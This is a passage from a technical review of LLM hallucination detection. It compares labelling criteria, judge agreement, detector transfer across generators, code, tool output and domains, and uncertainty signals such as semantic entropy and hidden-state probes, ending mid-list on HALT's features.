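The second control tested whether true additions caused the false alarms. It used 140 answers that both human annotators had marked as clean. GPT-5.6 Sol shortened each one to its core answer only by deleting words. People then checked that the core answer had survived, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

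GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to clean, and only four went from clean to flagged. One of the 45 was a real answer to the Salinger question, whose full version named the right book and added its publication date and a description of the plot.

True additions therefore account for more than half of these false alarms. The true share may be higher, because the people who checked the shortened answers confirmed only that the core was intact, not that all the additions were gone. But some of the alarms may have been justified. One answer that both annotators passed says that Greek and Roman artists coloured statues with a technique called "flesh-toning", which doesn't seem to be an established term.

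### Labels without a judge

An entailment model, like those in SHROOM, applies the faithfulness rule by design. Valjakka and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter entailment model the reference as the premise and the answer as the statement to check. It wrongly flagged 155 of Llama-3-8B's 166 clean answers and missed one of the 134 hallucinated ones. Across the three generators, at least 98% of its errors were false alarms.

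The reference answer "Melbourne", given for the question of which city the River Yarra flows through, shows why. One generator replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria. The single word "Melbourne" doesn't entail anything about Victoria. If the model sees the reference without the question, as the description of the test suggests, the word doesn't entail anything about a river either, so even a plain full-sentence answer could fail. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, kappa reached only 0.217 to 0.395. The best setting flagged an answer only if the probability of entailment was below 1%. Entailment is a more sensible test when the reference is a full text of the same kind as the output, as in SHROOM.

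ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, mostly made the opposite error of missing hallucinations once the researchers had tuned its threshold. The best threshold for Mistral-7B's long answers was 0.03, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 that many studies use. At that level, almost any shared word is enough for an answer to pass, and ROUGE missed 83 of the 153 hallucinations.

Some detector studies use a looser rule. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) counts an answer as factual if it contains the reference answer as a string. Under this rule, an answer that correctly names *The Catcher in the Rye* but gives the wrong date counts as factual, though both Helsinki definitions would flag it. "I am not sure" counts as hallucinated, though the Helsinki annotators would mark it clean because it makes no false claim. The paper acknowledges that its labeling doesn't check every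 claim in an answer.

### How far the results reach

The Helsinki study covers English questions with very short references, and answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Short references probably make the effect unusually large. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) suggests that benchmarks may disagree because they differ in how much of the world they make explicit. The reference for the Salinger question is only a title, so the faithfulness rule rejects any other true fact an answer adds about the book. If the reference were an encyclopedia article on the novel, it would support many of these additions, and the two definitions would agree more often.

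Longer answers were also harder to label. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20% to 23% of the 258 answers that a length limit had cut off. Since replies to open queries are often long, a kappa near 0.78 probably overstates agreement on them. The judges also had a reference answer for every question, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

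### A detector that keeps its criterion

A change of criterion can look like a failure to generalise. Suppose a detector has learned to apply the faithfulness rule without error, and researchers test it on 100 answers labelled for factual correctness. Thirty contain a false claim, 40 are correct with true additions, and 30 are correct with nothing added. The detector flags the first two groups and clears the third, so its accuracy is 60%, below the 70% it would get by clearing every answer.

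Someone who prompts a general model can change the criterion by editing a sentence in the prompt, but a trained detector has learned its criterion from its labels. In *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that more supervision often improves a detector's accuracy on familiar data but makes it transfer less well to other label definitions. They don't test this directly, though the Helsinki results show how large an effect a different definition can have.

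Training and test sets can easily differ in this way because the field often uses one label for both conflict with a source and errors about the world, as *HalluWorld* (2026) notes. Even the same human labels can lead to different verdicts, depending on how an evaluation treats each category. Annotators of FaithBench, a collection of model-written summaries, could mark content as consistent, questionable, benign or unwanted. The original evaluation counted questionable cases as hallucinated and benign ones as not hallucinated, while *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) left out both groups.

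Dziri and colleagues trained a classifier on the faithful and unfaithful replies in FaithDial, then tested it without further training on BEGIN, another dialogue benchmark. It scored 12.8 F1 points higher than classifiers trained on earlier dialogue datasets. Both datasets use much the same criterion, whether the supplied knowledge supports a reply, and FaithDial's annotators used BEGIN's categories. The result may therefore owe as much to the shared definition as to the classifier's ability to handle new data.

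HuDEx learned from both kinds of label. FaithDial's labels mark unsupported replies, while Chen and colleagues labelled the responses in FactCHD as factual or non-factual. HuDEx may have learned to switch between the two rules depending on whether the prompt contains background knowledge, but Lee and colleagues don't test this. Their prompt uses the phrase "incorrect or unsupported information" in both cases. For a general query with no reference, "unsupported" could mean anything the model can't confirm, or it could add nothing to "incorrect". Part of the difference between HuDEx and GPT-4o on those queries could come from how each model interprets that word.

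The types of error a detector makes can help show whether it has lost skill or is just applying a different criterion. A detector that still applies the faithfulness rule when tested for correctness will catch false claims, and its new errors will mostly be false alarms on true claims that are not in the source. A detector trained for correctness will miss those unsupported claims when tested for faithfulness, which matters most for summaries. Researchers can check by having people relabel a sample of the test items under the training criterion. If the detector's accuracy recovers on the new labels, most of the apparent failure came from the change of definition.

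## Which changes of task, generator and domain a text-reading detector survives

A detector can fail because its test differs from its training, even when the definition of hallucination stays the same. For example, a different model may have written the errors, or the answers may be code instead of prose. Several studies of detectors that read only text change one such condition and keep most of the others fixed.

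### Errors written by another model

In 2024, Amazon researchers tested how detectors handle a change of generator in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. They took 1,000 correct replies from each of three collections of conversations and had six language models write false versions. Each model wrote three false versions of every reply, one with a wrong name, one that strayed off topic and one that made no sense. They then trained a separate detector on each model's false versions and tested it on those from the other five.

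All of these detectors were fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The results list them by the model that generated the training errors, so the entry for Llama 2 13B is RoBERTa trained on that model's errors, not a fine-tuned Llama. It doesn't show how a Llama-based detector such as HuDEx would perform.

The table shows F1 on conversations from OpenDialKG.

| Who wrote the training errors | Same models' errors | Other models' errors (average) |
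|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.977 | 0.651 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.955 | 0.797 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.932 | 0.814 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.870 | 0.841 |
| Mixtral-Large | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Both Llama 2 models | 0.950 | 0.794 |
| Both Claude 3 models | 0.904 | 0.847 |
| Both Mixtral models | 0.862 | 0.909 |
| The smaller model of each family | 0.929 | 0.826 |
| The larger model of each family | 0.893 | 0.921 |
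| *Always "hallucinated"* | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Training RoBERTa on Llama 2 13B's errors gave the best score on familiar errors and the worst on unfamiliar ones. This model's false replies probably shared some obvious feature that RoBERTa learned but that didn't help it detect other errors. Claude 3 Sonnet's errors were harder to detect, and training on them led to no drop in score on unfamiliar errors. A near-perfect score on familiar synthetic errors can therefore be a sign that the detector will do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

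All these results look weaker next to the bottom row. Each dataset has three false replies for every correct one, so a detector that flags everything has 75% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.857, assuming the test portions keep this ratio. Only four of the eleven training sets produce a detector that beats this F1 on other models' errors.

The researchers also left one kind of error out of the training data at a time. Without the nonsensical replies, the average F1 on such replies stayed at 0.932. Without the wrong names, F1 on wrong names fell from 0.858 to 0.451. Off-topic replies presumably teach a detector most of what it needs to spot nonsense, but neither off-topic nor nonsensical replies teach it to spot a wrong name, such as LeBron James given as the singer of a Chris Brown song.

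*HalluPeer* reports almost no drop in detection performance after a change of generator. Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences in human-written conference reviews so that they misdescribed the paper under review, for example with a wrong number or an invented comparison. Another copy of Qwen3-32B was tuned to detect these errors and then tested on reviews that Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B had altered by the same procedure. On NeurIPS reviews, its F1 was 89.8% for Qwen's errors, 87.8% for Mistral's and 91.7% for Llama's.

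The two studies differ in ways that could explain the contrast. In the Amazon study, models wrote whole replies, which gave their own style ample opportunity to show. In HalluPeer, models changed single sentences inside a human review and were told to preserve its style. HalluPeer's detector is also far larger than RoBERTa.

*HalluPeer* concludes that the detector recognises contradictions with the reviewed paper rather than quirks of wording. The test rules out a quirk peculiar to Qwen, but it doesn't quite establish that conclusion, because all three language models may leave similar traces when they rewrite a human sentence, and the clean reviews contain no such rewriting. A useful control would be clean reviews in which a model had reworded some sentences without changing their meaning.

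### From mathematics to code

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector called TokenHD on mathematics and tested it on programming. Hallucination here means a mistake in reasoning, such as a wrong intermediate result. TokenHD gives every token of an answer a risk score and flags tokens that score above 0.5. The training data are solutions by GPT-4o-mini in which several other models marked the errors.

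Each result is a pair of numbers. The first is the F1 on tokens within answers that contain an error. For example, if a solution has 40 wrong tokens and the detector flags 50 tokens, 25 of them correctly, its precision is 50%, its recall is 62.5% and its F1 is 55.6%. The second number is the percentage of tokens in error-free answers that the detector leaves unflagged. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0 on the first measure and 100 on the second.

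Even when the second number is 99%, the detector wrongly flags an average of four tokens in a correct 400-token answer. If these errors are spread evenly, every correct answer gets a false alarm, but most get none if the errors cluster in a few answers.

| Test set | Who wrote the answers | Trained on maths only | Trained on maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (Math-500) | GPT-4o-mini | 64.55 / 98.71 | 64.56 / 98.63 |
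| Code (CodeElo) | GPT-4o-mini | 49.37 / 98.95 | 73.61 / 95.14 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | GPT-4o-mini | 41.30 / 98.70 | 70.16 / 93.55 |
| Maths (Math-500) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.42 / 95.92 | 42.47 / 97.24 |
| Code (CodeElo) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.35 / 94.66 | 68.21 / 91.01 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench-Lite) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.57 / 97.59 | 56.80 / 90.02 |

The maths-trained detector's F1 fell by 15 to 23 points when it moved from maths to code written by the same generator. It didn't flag more of the correct answers, so the drop probably came from missed errors. A detector also trained on code did better on code than on maths, so the code itself isn't harder to check. Some of the improvement from training on code came with more false alarms, which rose from about 1% to between 5% and 6% of the tokens in correct programs.

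GPT-5 labelled the errors in the test data, together with o3 for maths and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for code. Part of the drop may therefore come from a different standard for which tokens in a faulty program count as wrong.

The detector's score fell by 23 points on Gemini's maths solutions. Training on mixed data that included maths solutions by Gemini raised the score by only one point, so the new generator's unfamiliar style can't be the main problem. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find, or the labels for them may be less reliable. Studies that report only the score before and after a change of generator can't distinguish between these explanations.

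The maths-trained TokenHD detector also worked on science and finance questions, where it beat GPT-4.1 and came close to o4-mini. Many of those answers are also chains of calculation, so the detector's performance may depend more on the form of an answer than on its subject.

### Code and tool output as evidence

A coding assistant's answer has to fit an existing program, and an assistant that calls outside tools has to report their output correctly. Both tasks are grounded, but their text looks very different from a news article and its summary.

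Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a test for coding answers in *Beyond Document Grounding* by planting small errors in correct ones. In one answer, a model replaced a real function name with the invented `set_active_device`, and the detector has to mark exactly those characters as hallucinated. The table gives the results on 2,015 answers from repositories that do not appear in the training data.

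| Detector | Training for this task | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | no, only prose answers | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | none, prompt only | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | none, prompt only | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | yes | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

LettuceDetect-large is an earlier detector from the same group and was trained on RAGTruth. Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion parameters, while the best-performing detector has 2 billion. The two prompted judges found at least half of the erroneous text but also flagged far too much text that contained no errors.

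Four ready-made detectors that label the whole answer did no better than flagging all 2,015 answers would. Their F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, and flagging everything would give 0.67 because 50.3% of the answers contain an error. MiniCheck-7B, a model built to check claims against documents, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, so it appears to have flagged every answer.

Kovács and colleagues explain that most of the judges treated correct new code as unsupported. A bug fix has to contain something that isn't yet in the program, so a rule that suits summaries gives the wrong result. The criterion is part of the problem, but a prompt written for the coding task raised Nemotron's precision only from 0.11 to 0.13.

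The format of the evidence made a large difference to span F1, even with the same judge and prompt. With a general prompt, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.60 to 0.67 on research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages, but only 0.33 on tool output and 0.18 on code.

The trained detector's 0.60 also needs a caveat, because the same procedure planted the errors in its training and test data. Its lowest span F1 on any source was 0.574 on RAGTruth, where models made the errors without being told to, even though it had also trained on RAGTruth.

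*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) compared transferred detectors with ones trained for the task. Its test set has 11,606 conversations in which an assistant calls a tool and then answers the user. An answer can fail by contradicting the tool's output, embellishing it, or offering to do something no available tool can do, such as booking a restaurant. The scores below are average F1, in percent.

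| Detector | Exact spans | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three prompted judges, no examples | 65.5 to 67.8 | 64.5 to 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on other tool conversations | 47.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |

The judges, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6, located errors much better than any transferred detector, but the detector trained on RAGTruth was better at identifying which answers contained errors. The choice between a general model and a transferred detector may therefore depend on whether the user needs to flag answers with errors or correct them.

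The span column also omits many failures, because it covers only hallucinated answers whose error type the detector had already identified. The detector trained on ToolHACE still had a span score of 73.8 on what appears to be a Russian version of the test, while its score on whole answers fell from 95.4 to 46.6.

Training on other tool conversations helped surprisingly little, given that Ivanov and colleagues had planted errors in them by much the same procedure. For detectors trained on RAGTruth, the definition of hallucination had changed as well as the format, since a detector cannot learn from RAGTruth that a friendly offer counts as hallucination. The group also writes that adding worked examples to the judges' prompts sharply reduced the judges' span scores, but the table shows changes ranging from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 2.0.

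### A new subject

A detector trained on general text can perform close to chance on scientific claims. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* tested the DeBERTa detector on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. Its AUROC fell from 0.977 on HaluEval to 0.515 on SciFact, where its accuracy was 34.9% and its F1 was 0.517. A detector that flagged all 106 test claims would get the same accuracy and F1 if 37 of the claims were false.

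The paper attributes the failure to technical vocabulary and cautious scientific phrasing. The detector could equally well have failed because HaluEval's length and style shortcuts were no longer available.

The researchers then trained three detectors on 484 SciFact claims.

| Detector | AUROC on SciFact |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval only | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact only | 0.582 |
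| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact only | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT's pretraining on biomedical papers helped far more than training on thousands of labelled hallucinations from another field. The differences among the three DeBERTa versions are too small to interpret, because with so few claims the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06.

A change of source within one field is much easier. In *HalluPeer*, the detector trained on NeurIPS reviews had an F1 of 0.90 on reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference. Training on ICLR reviews gave 0.89.

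### From planted errors to real ones

Nearly all of these tests use planted errors, but a useful detector must also find real ones. To test this for *HalluPeer*, two experts checked 1,161 genuine NeurIPS reviews against the submitted papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations by the reviewers. The tuned detectors had been trained only on planted errors in ICLR reviews.

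| Detector | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 19 | about 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 16 | about 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 14 | about 388 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The tuned Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors, which is evidence of transfer. Because people wrote these errors, the result also weakens the suspicion that the detector only recognises sentences that a model has rewritten. But with only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 85%, and the untuned version missed only one.

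Tuning also helped much less on genuine reviews than on those with planted errors. On altered NeurIPS reviews, the detector trained on ICLR reviews had an accuracy of 86%, compared with 63% for the prompted Qwen3-32B. On the genuine reviews, their balanced accuracies were 89% and 83%. The advantage shrank from 23 points to 6, mostly because the prompted model did much better on real errors. Those errors may have been more blatant than the planted ones, since the experts could list only what they noticed.

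Claude Opus 4.7 is the more practical choice for an editor who wants few false alarms. It missed three errors but flagged only 20 reviews, compared with 272 for the tuned Qwen3-32B. The paper suggests using the tuned detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. That makes sense if a missed error would be serious, although someone would have to check about 14 reviews for every real hallucination.

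Some of the false alarms occur because reviewers often quote a paper's exaggerated claims to criticise them, and the detector flags the quotation. In a separate check of 200 passages that a tuned detector had flagged, the experts confirmed only 11.

### Ready-made detectors on a mixed benchmark

Most users take an existing detector instead of training one. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing detectors on 6,500 items, half of them hallucinated, from datasets of sentence pairs, question answering and summaries. The group works at Quotient AI, whose own detector ranked first. The table gives accuracy in percent, overall and on four of the 18 sources.

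| System | How it reads the answer | Overall | SNLI (sentence pairs) | PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | GovReport (long summaries) | XSum (one-sentence summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | by sentence | 82.1 | 88.5 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 71.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | by sentence | 80.8 | 88.0 | 57.2 | 50.9 | 72.0 |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | whole | 80.8 | 69.9 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 72.5 |
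| Ragas Faithfulness | by claim | 78.7 | 85.8 | 58.6 | 70.3 | 61.7 |
| Azure Groundedness | not disclosed | 78.4 | 86.9 | 59.6 | 50.0 | 79.8 |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | whole | 74.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 91.5 | 60.6 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | not disclosed | 72.7 | 74.9 | 54.2 | 88.2 | 60.1 |

The overall ranking poorly predicts how systems compare on any one task. The top system leads by 1.3 points overall but trails Lynx by 35 points on GovReport, a set of government reports. Azure's length limit excluded 304 of the longest items, so its overall score may be slightly too high.

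Emery and colleagues suspect that some systems had trained on some of the sources. That could explain Lynx's score on PubMedQA, where no other system exceeds 67%.

Lynx and Ragas also expect a question. Sentence pairs and summaries don't have one, so the researchers entered the word "None". This may have hurt Lynx on sentence pairs, where it scored between 66% and 76%. But Lynx did very well on long summaries with the same "None", so the missing question can't fully explain its lower scores on sentence pairs.

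Results differ more clearly between detectors that check one sentence at a time and those that read the answer and document as continuous text. MiniCheck and Quotient Detections, which check single sentences, did well on short items but flagged nearly every long summary, including the correct ones. According to the researchers, a sentence taken out of its summary loses the context that explains its pronouns and references.

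Checking sentence by sentence also makes false alarms more likely as a text gets longer. In this test, MiniCheck's verdict was "hallucinated" if even one sentence failed. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm, a correct seven-sentence summary would have a 52% chance of being flagged.

The high scores of Lynx and HHEM on long summaries are weak evidence that they can check facts, because the false summaries are real summaries of other documents. A detector can reject a summary about farm subsidies when the report is about submarines just by comparing their topics. Reviews with altered sentences are a much harder test for a detector that reads the whole text at once. *HalluPeer* found that HHEM's accuracy on these reviews was 51%, barely above chance, and rose to 64% when it judged the sentences one by one.

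The benchmark also assumes that every human-written summary is faithful to its document, but Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries in XSum, a collection of BBC articles. If that rate holds here and half the XSum items are mismatched, a perfect faithfulness checker would reject all the mismatched summaries and 76.9% of the supposedly faithful ones. Its accuracy would be about 62%, close to what Ragas, HHEM and Vertex scored, and Azure's 79.8% would suggest that it accepts unsupported content.

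The researchers also added ten irrelevant passages to each faithful item, to imitate a search that returns some useless results. They added none to the hallucinated items, because a new passage might accidentally support a false answer. This probably led the systems to raise more false alarms, because it made correct answers harder to verify without making false ones harder to reject.

### Training choices that helped

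Adding code to TokenHD's training data raised its F1 on GPT-4o-mini's programs by 24 to 29 points and left its maths score unchanged. The detector had then seen the task, so this avoids the need for zero-shot transfer rather than improving it. Min and colleagues also tried training separate detectors on different data and merging their weights, which takes less compute. Merging worked nearly as well on code but lowered the score on GPT-4o-mini's maths solutions by at least 14 points. With one merging method, the detector wrongly flagged 73% of the tokens in Gemini's correct solutions.

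Training a detector on errors from several generators helps it detect errors from generators it has not seen. In the Amazon study, mixing generators raised the average F1 on unseen generators' errors from 0.846 to 0.878, with the amount of training data held constant. The scores also varied less from one generator to another. However, F1 on errors from generators used in training fell from 0.938 to 0.912.

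The score depended heavily on which models were mixed. Combining the larger model of each family gave 0.921 on OpenDialKG, while combining the two Llama models gave only 0.794. The test was somewhat easy for the mixtures of three families, because their training data included output from a model closely related to each unseen generator. Mixing generators didn't help on a new set of conversations, where the average F1 was 0.858 with mixing and 0.867 without.

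The same study tried to remove the style shortcut by telling the generators to imitate the correct replies. The results are hard to interpret. False replies written without this instruction were easier to tell from correct ones, but detectors trained on them did better on other models' errors, with an average F1 of 0.867 against 0.846. On new conversations, the paper's summary table shows better results with the instruction, while the detailed table in its appendix shows better results without it.

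Inspecting the data for specific shortcuts and removing them is more convincing. Ivanov and colleagues noticed that 99% of their false offers of help contained the phrase "Would you like", so they reworded these offers and added similar ones to correct answers. They also found that two kinds of error could be detected from length. For those, they created the correct examples by keeping the wrong answer word for word and changing the tool's output to make it correct, so a detector could only tell the two apart by reading that output.

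Better training labels also improved the detectors. Min and colleagues had four models mark the errors in each training solution. A simple average of their marks agreed poorly with the stronger models that labelled the test set (token F1 of 60.2). Giving more weight to the more reliable models raised the F1 to 78.2, and detectors trained on the weighted labels did better on all the maths tests. They also beat detectors trained on the best single model's labels, so even the weaker models' marks were useful.

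## Whether signals from inside the generator carry over to unseen tasks

Detectors that measure the generator's uncertainty need no document or search, so they are attractive when the user has supplied no source text. However, a generator can have low uncertainty about a false answer or high uncertainty about a true one.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares an answer with other answers that the generator gives to the same prompt. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. The generator first writes a main answer at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable next token. It then writes *N* samples at temperature 1, where the choice is partly random. The detector splits the main answer into sentences and compares each sentence with every sample. In one version, an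 inference model estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence, and the detector averages the results:

score of a sentence = (1/*N*) × the sum of its *N* contradiction probabilities

Suppose a sentence in the main answer gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine won approval. Two of five samples also give 2021, two give 2019 and one gives 2020. If the inference model assigns 0 to each sample that agrees and 1 to each that contradicts, the sentence scores 3/5, or 0.6.

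Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. The detector puts two sampled answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other, so "2019" and "in the year 2019" count as one answer. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, then

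entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

If five of ten answers give 2019, three give 2021 and two give 2020, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten give the same year, it is 0. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the generator assigned it instead of counting them equally. Either way, the score applies to the question as a whole, so the correct answer, 2019, gets the same score as the wrong answers, 2021 and 2020.

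A probe is a small classifier trained on the generator's internal states, also called hidden states. For a token whose hidden state is the list of numbers *h*, a linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training on labelled answers sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the hidden state is *h* = (2, −1), with *w* = (1.5, 1) and *b* = −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probability of hallucination is 0.73. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers.

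Probes need little extra compute because the generator computes its hidden states anyway. In tests for *TDGNet*, 100 queries took 430 seconds with a linear probe and 2,101 seconds with semantic entropy, which needed five answers per query.

Only the probe needs training, so only it can learn patterns that hold in its training set but fail elsewhere. The two sampling methods carry over only a threshold for flagging outputs, but their accuracy still depends on the task. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) reproduces scores from an earlier comparison on three datasets. SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.91 on CoQA (conversations about a passage), 0.65 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and 0.68 on XSum (summaries). Semantic entropy scored 0.78, 0.55 and 0.47 respectively.

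Sampling also works poorly when many different answers are acceptable. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reasoning tasks, where several valid routes can lead to the right result. It also applies to the creative requests in HaluEval's general set.

Liu and colleagues' detector measures how far a hidden state would have to move to change the generator's most likely next token, and treats a short distance as a sign of uncertainty. On commonsense questions answered by Llama 3.2 3B, it had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for perplexity. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't train a classifier on the hidden state, so it has no labelled training set to overfit.

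### Errors that the generator repeats

Neither sampling method can detect an error that the generator makes every time. If every sample gives 2021, the SelfCheckGPT score and the entropy are both 0, just as they would be for a correct answer that the generator gives consistently. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) lists this as a weakness of SelfCheckGPT. Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a detector only of confabulations, their term for hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as wrong.

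*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error formally. Let *g* be the generator's most probable answer and *r*₁ to *r*ₖ its samples. The error is self-consistent if

*g* is wrong, and *r*₁ ≡ *r*₂ ≡ … ≡ *r*ₖ ≡ *g*,

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The study uses 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. More samples or a higher temperature would give the generator more chances to contradict itself, so the number of self-consistent errors depends partly on these settings.

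Such errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The share would be higher if it included outputs with the same meaning in different words. The paper proposes training the generator to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, but someone who only has access to a finished model can't do this.

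A signal from a single run may not solve the problem either. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "Ghost" hallucinations, which recur across runs, from "Flickering" ones, which change. Ghost hallucinations were harder to detect both from agreement between runs, as expected, and from a signal taken within one run.

### From one question set to another

Published tests of transfer between datasets seem to conflict. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect hallucinations from hidden states in one middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. They used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o labelled each of Qwen's answers by comparing it with a reference. When they trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC was mostly between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer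 included.

The *TDGNet* tests gave much lower scores. They used LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The table compares TDGNet with CCS, a linear method that looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Scores in bold are for the dataset the detector was trained on.

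| Detector and training set | Maths | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, maths | **0.59** | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| CCS, CommonsenseQA | 0.51 | **0.56** | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| CCS, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.59 |
| CCS, TriviaQA | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | **0.54** |
| TDGNet, maths | **0.72** | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| TDGNet, CommonsenseQA | 0.55 | **0.65** | 0.59 | 0.58 |
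| TDGNet, HotpotQA | 0.61 | 0.59 | **0.64** | 0.62 |
| TDGNet, TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | **0.72** |

On average, CCS fell from 0.57 on familiar data to 0.53 on unfamiliar data, and TDGNet fell from 0.68 to 0.57. The paper concludes that TDGNet generalises more robustly. TDGNet still scored higher on unfamiliar data, but both methods lost about 60% of their margin over chance.

CCS scored at most 0.60 on familiar data, so its scores had little room to fall on unseen data. On TriviaQA, the version trained on HotpotQA even beat the one trained on TriviaQA. CCS's near-chance scores elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that probes in general don't transfer. The detector in *DRIFT*, a small transformer trained on thousands of labelled answers, scored much higher on familiar data.

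The datasets also differ: three of the four in *DRIFT* contain questions with short factual answers, and only MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, whereas TDGNet was tested on transfer between arithmetic, commonsense and trivia. Task similarity can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because TDGNet scored only 0.57 to 0.62 between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which both contain factual questions.

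The choice of layer probably matters too. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that AUROC on WebQuestions peaked around layer 20 of Qwen's 28 and then declined, while TDGNet uses hidden states and attention from the final layer. For the transfer test, Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed layer 19 to avoid tuning it on each target dataset, but that layer is next to the peak for WebQuestions, which is one of the targets. The peak was around layer 14 in Llama 2 and layer 28 in Gemma 3, so users of another generator would have to search for the best layer again.

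A third set of results falls in between. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained four existing detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, keeping the generator the same. The benchmarks cover factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and tool use. The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.637 to 0.680, above the 0.5 expected by chance but below the 0.715 of InterrogateLLM, a method that needs no training.

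Much of the signal used by the detector in *DRIFT* seems to reflect whether the generator can answer the question at all. With Qwen, the detector scored 0.82 to 0.87 on familiar data before the generator had written any answer. On MMLU-Pro, seeing the whole answer instead of its first 5% added only 4.9 points. Such a signal may explain the paper's good results, because obscure questions are difficult in any trivia set. Summarisation is different because the facts are in the document and the generator's mistake may be a single altered detail. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not test summarisation, and they say their method can't detect errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning.

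### Whole groups of tasks held out

HALT, the detector by Shapiro and colleagues, uses token probabilities instead of hidden states. Many commercial interfaces provide these probabilities for the 20 or so most likely tokens at each step. A generator might give "2021" a probability of 97%, or it might give "2021" 40% and "2019" 35%. It can write "2021" in both cases, but the probabilities in the second show that "2019" was almost as likely.

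For each token, HALT takes the logarithms of 20 probabilities and adds five summary features:

- their average
- the rank of the chosen token
- the entropy of the 20 options
- the entropy of the options without the chosen token
- the change since the previous token in how close the choice was

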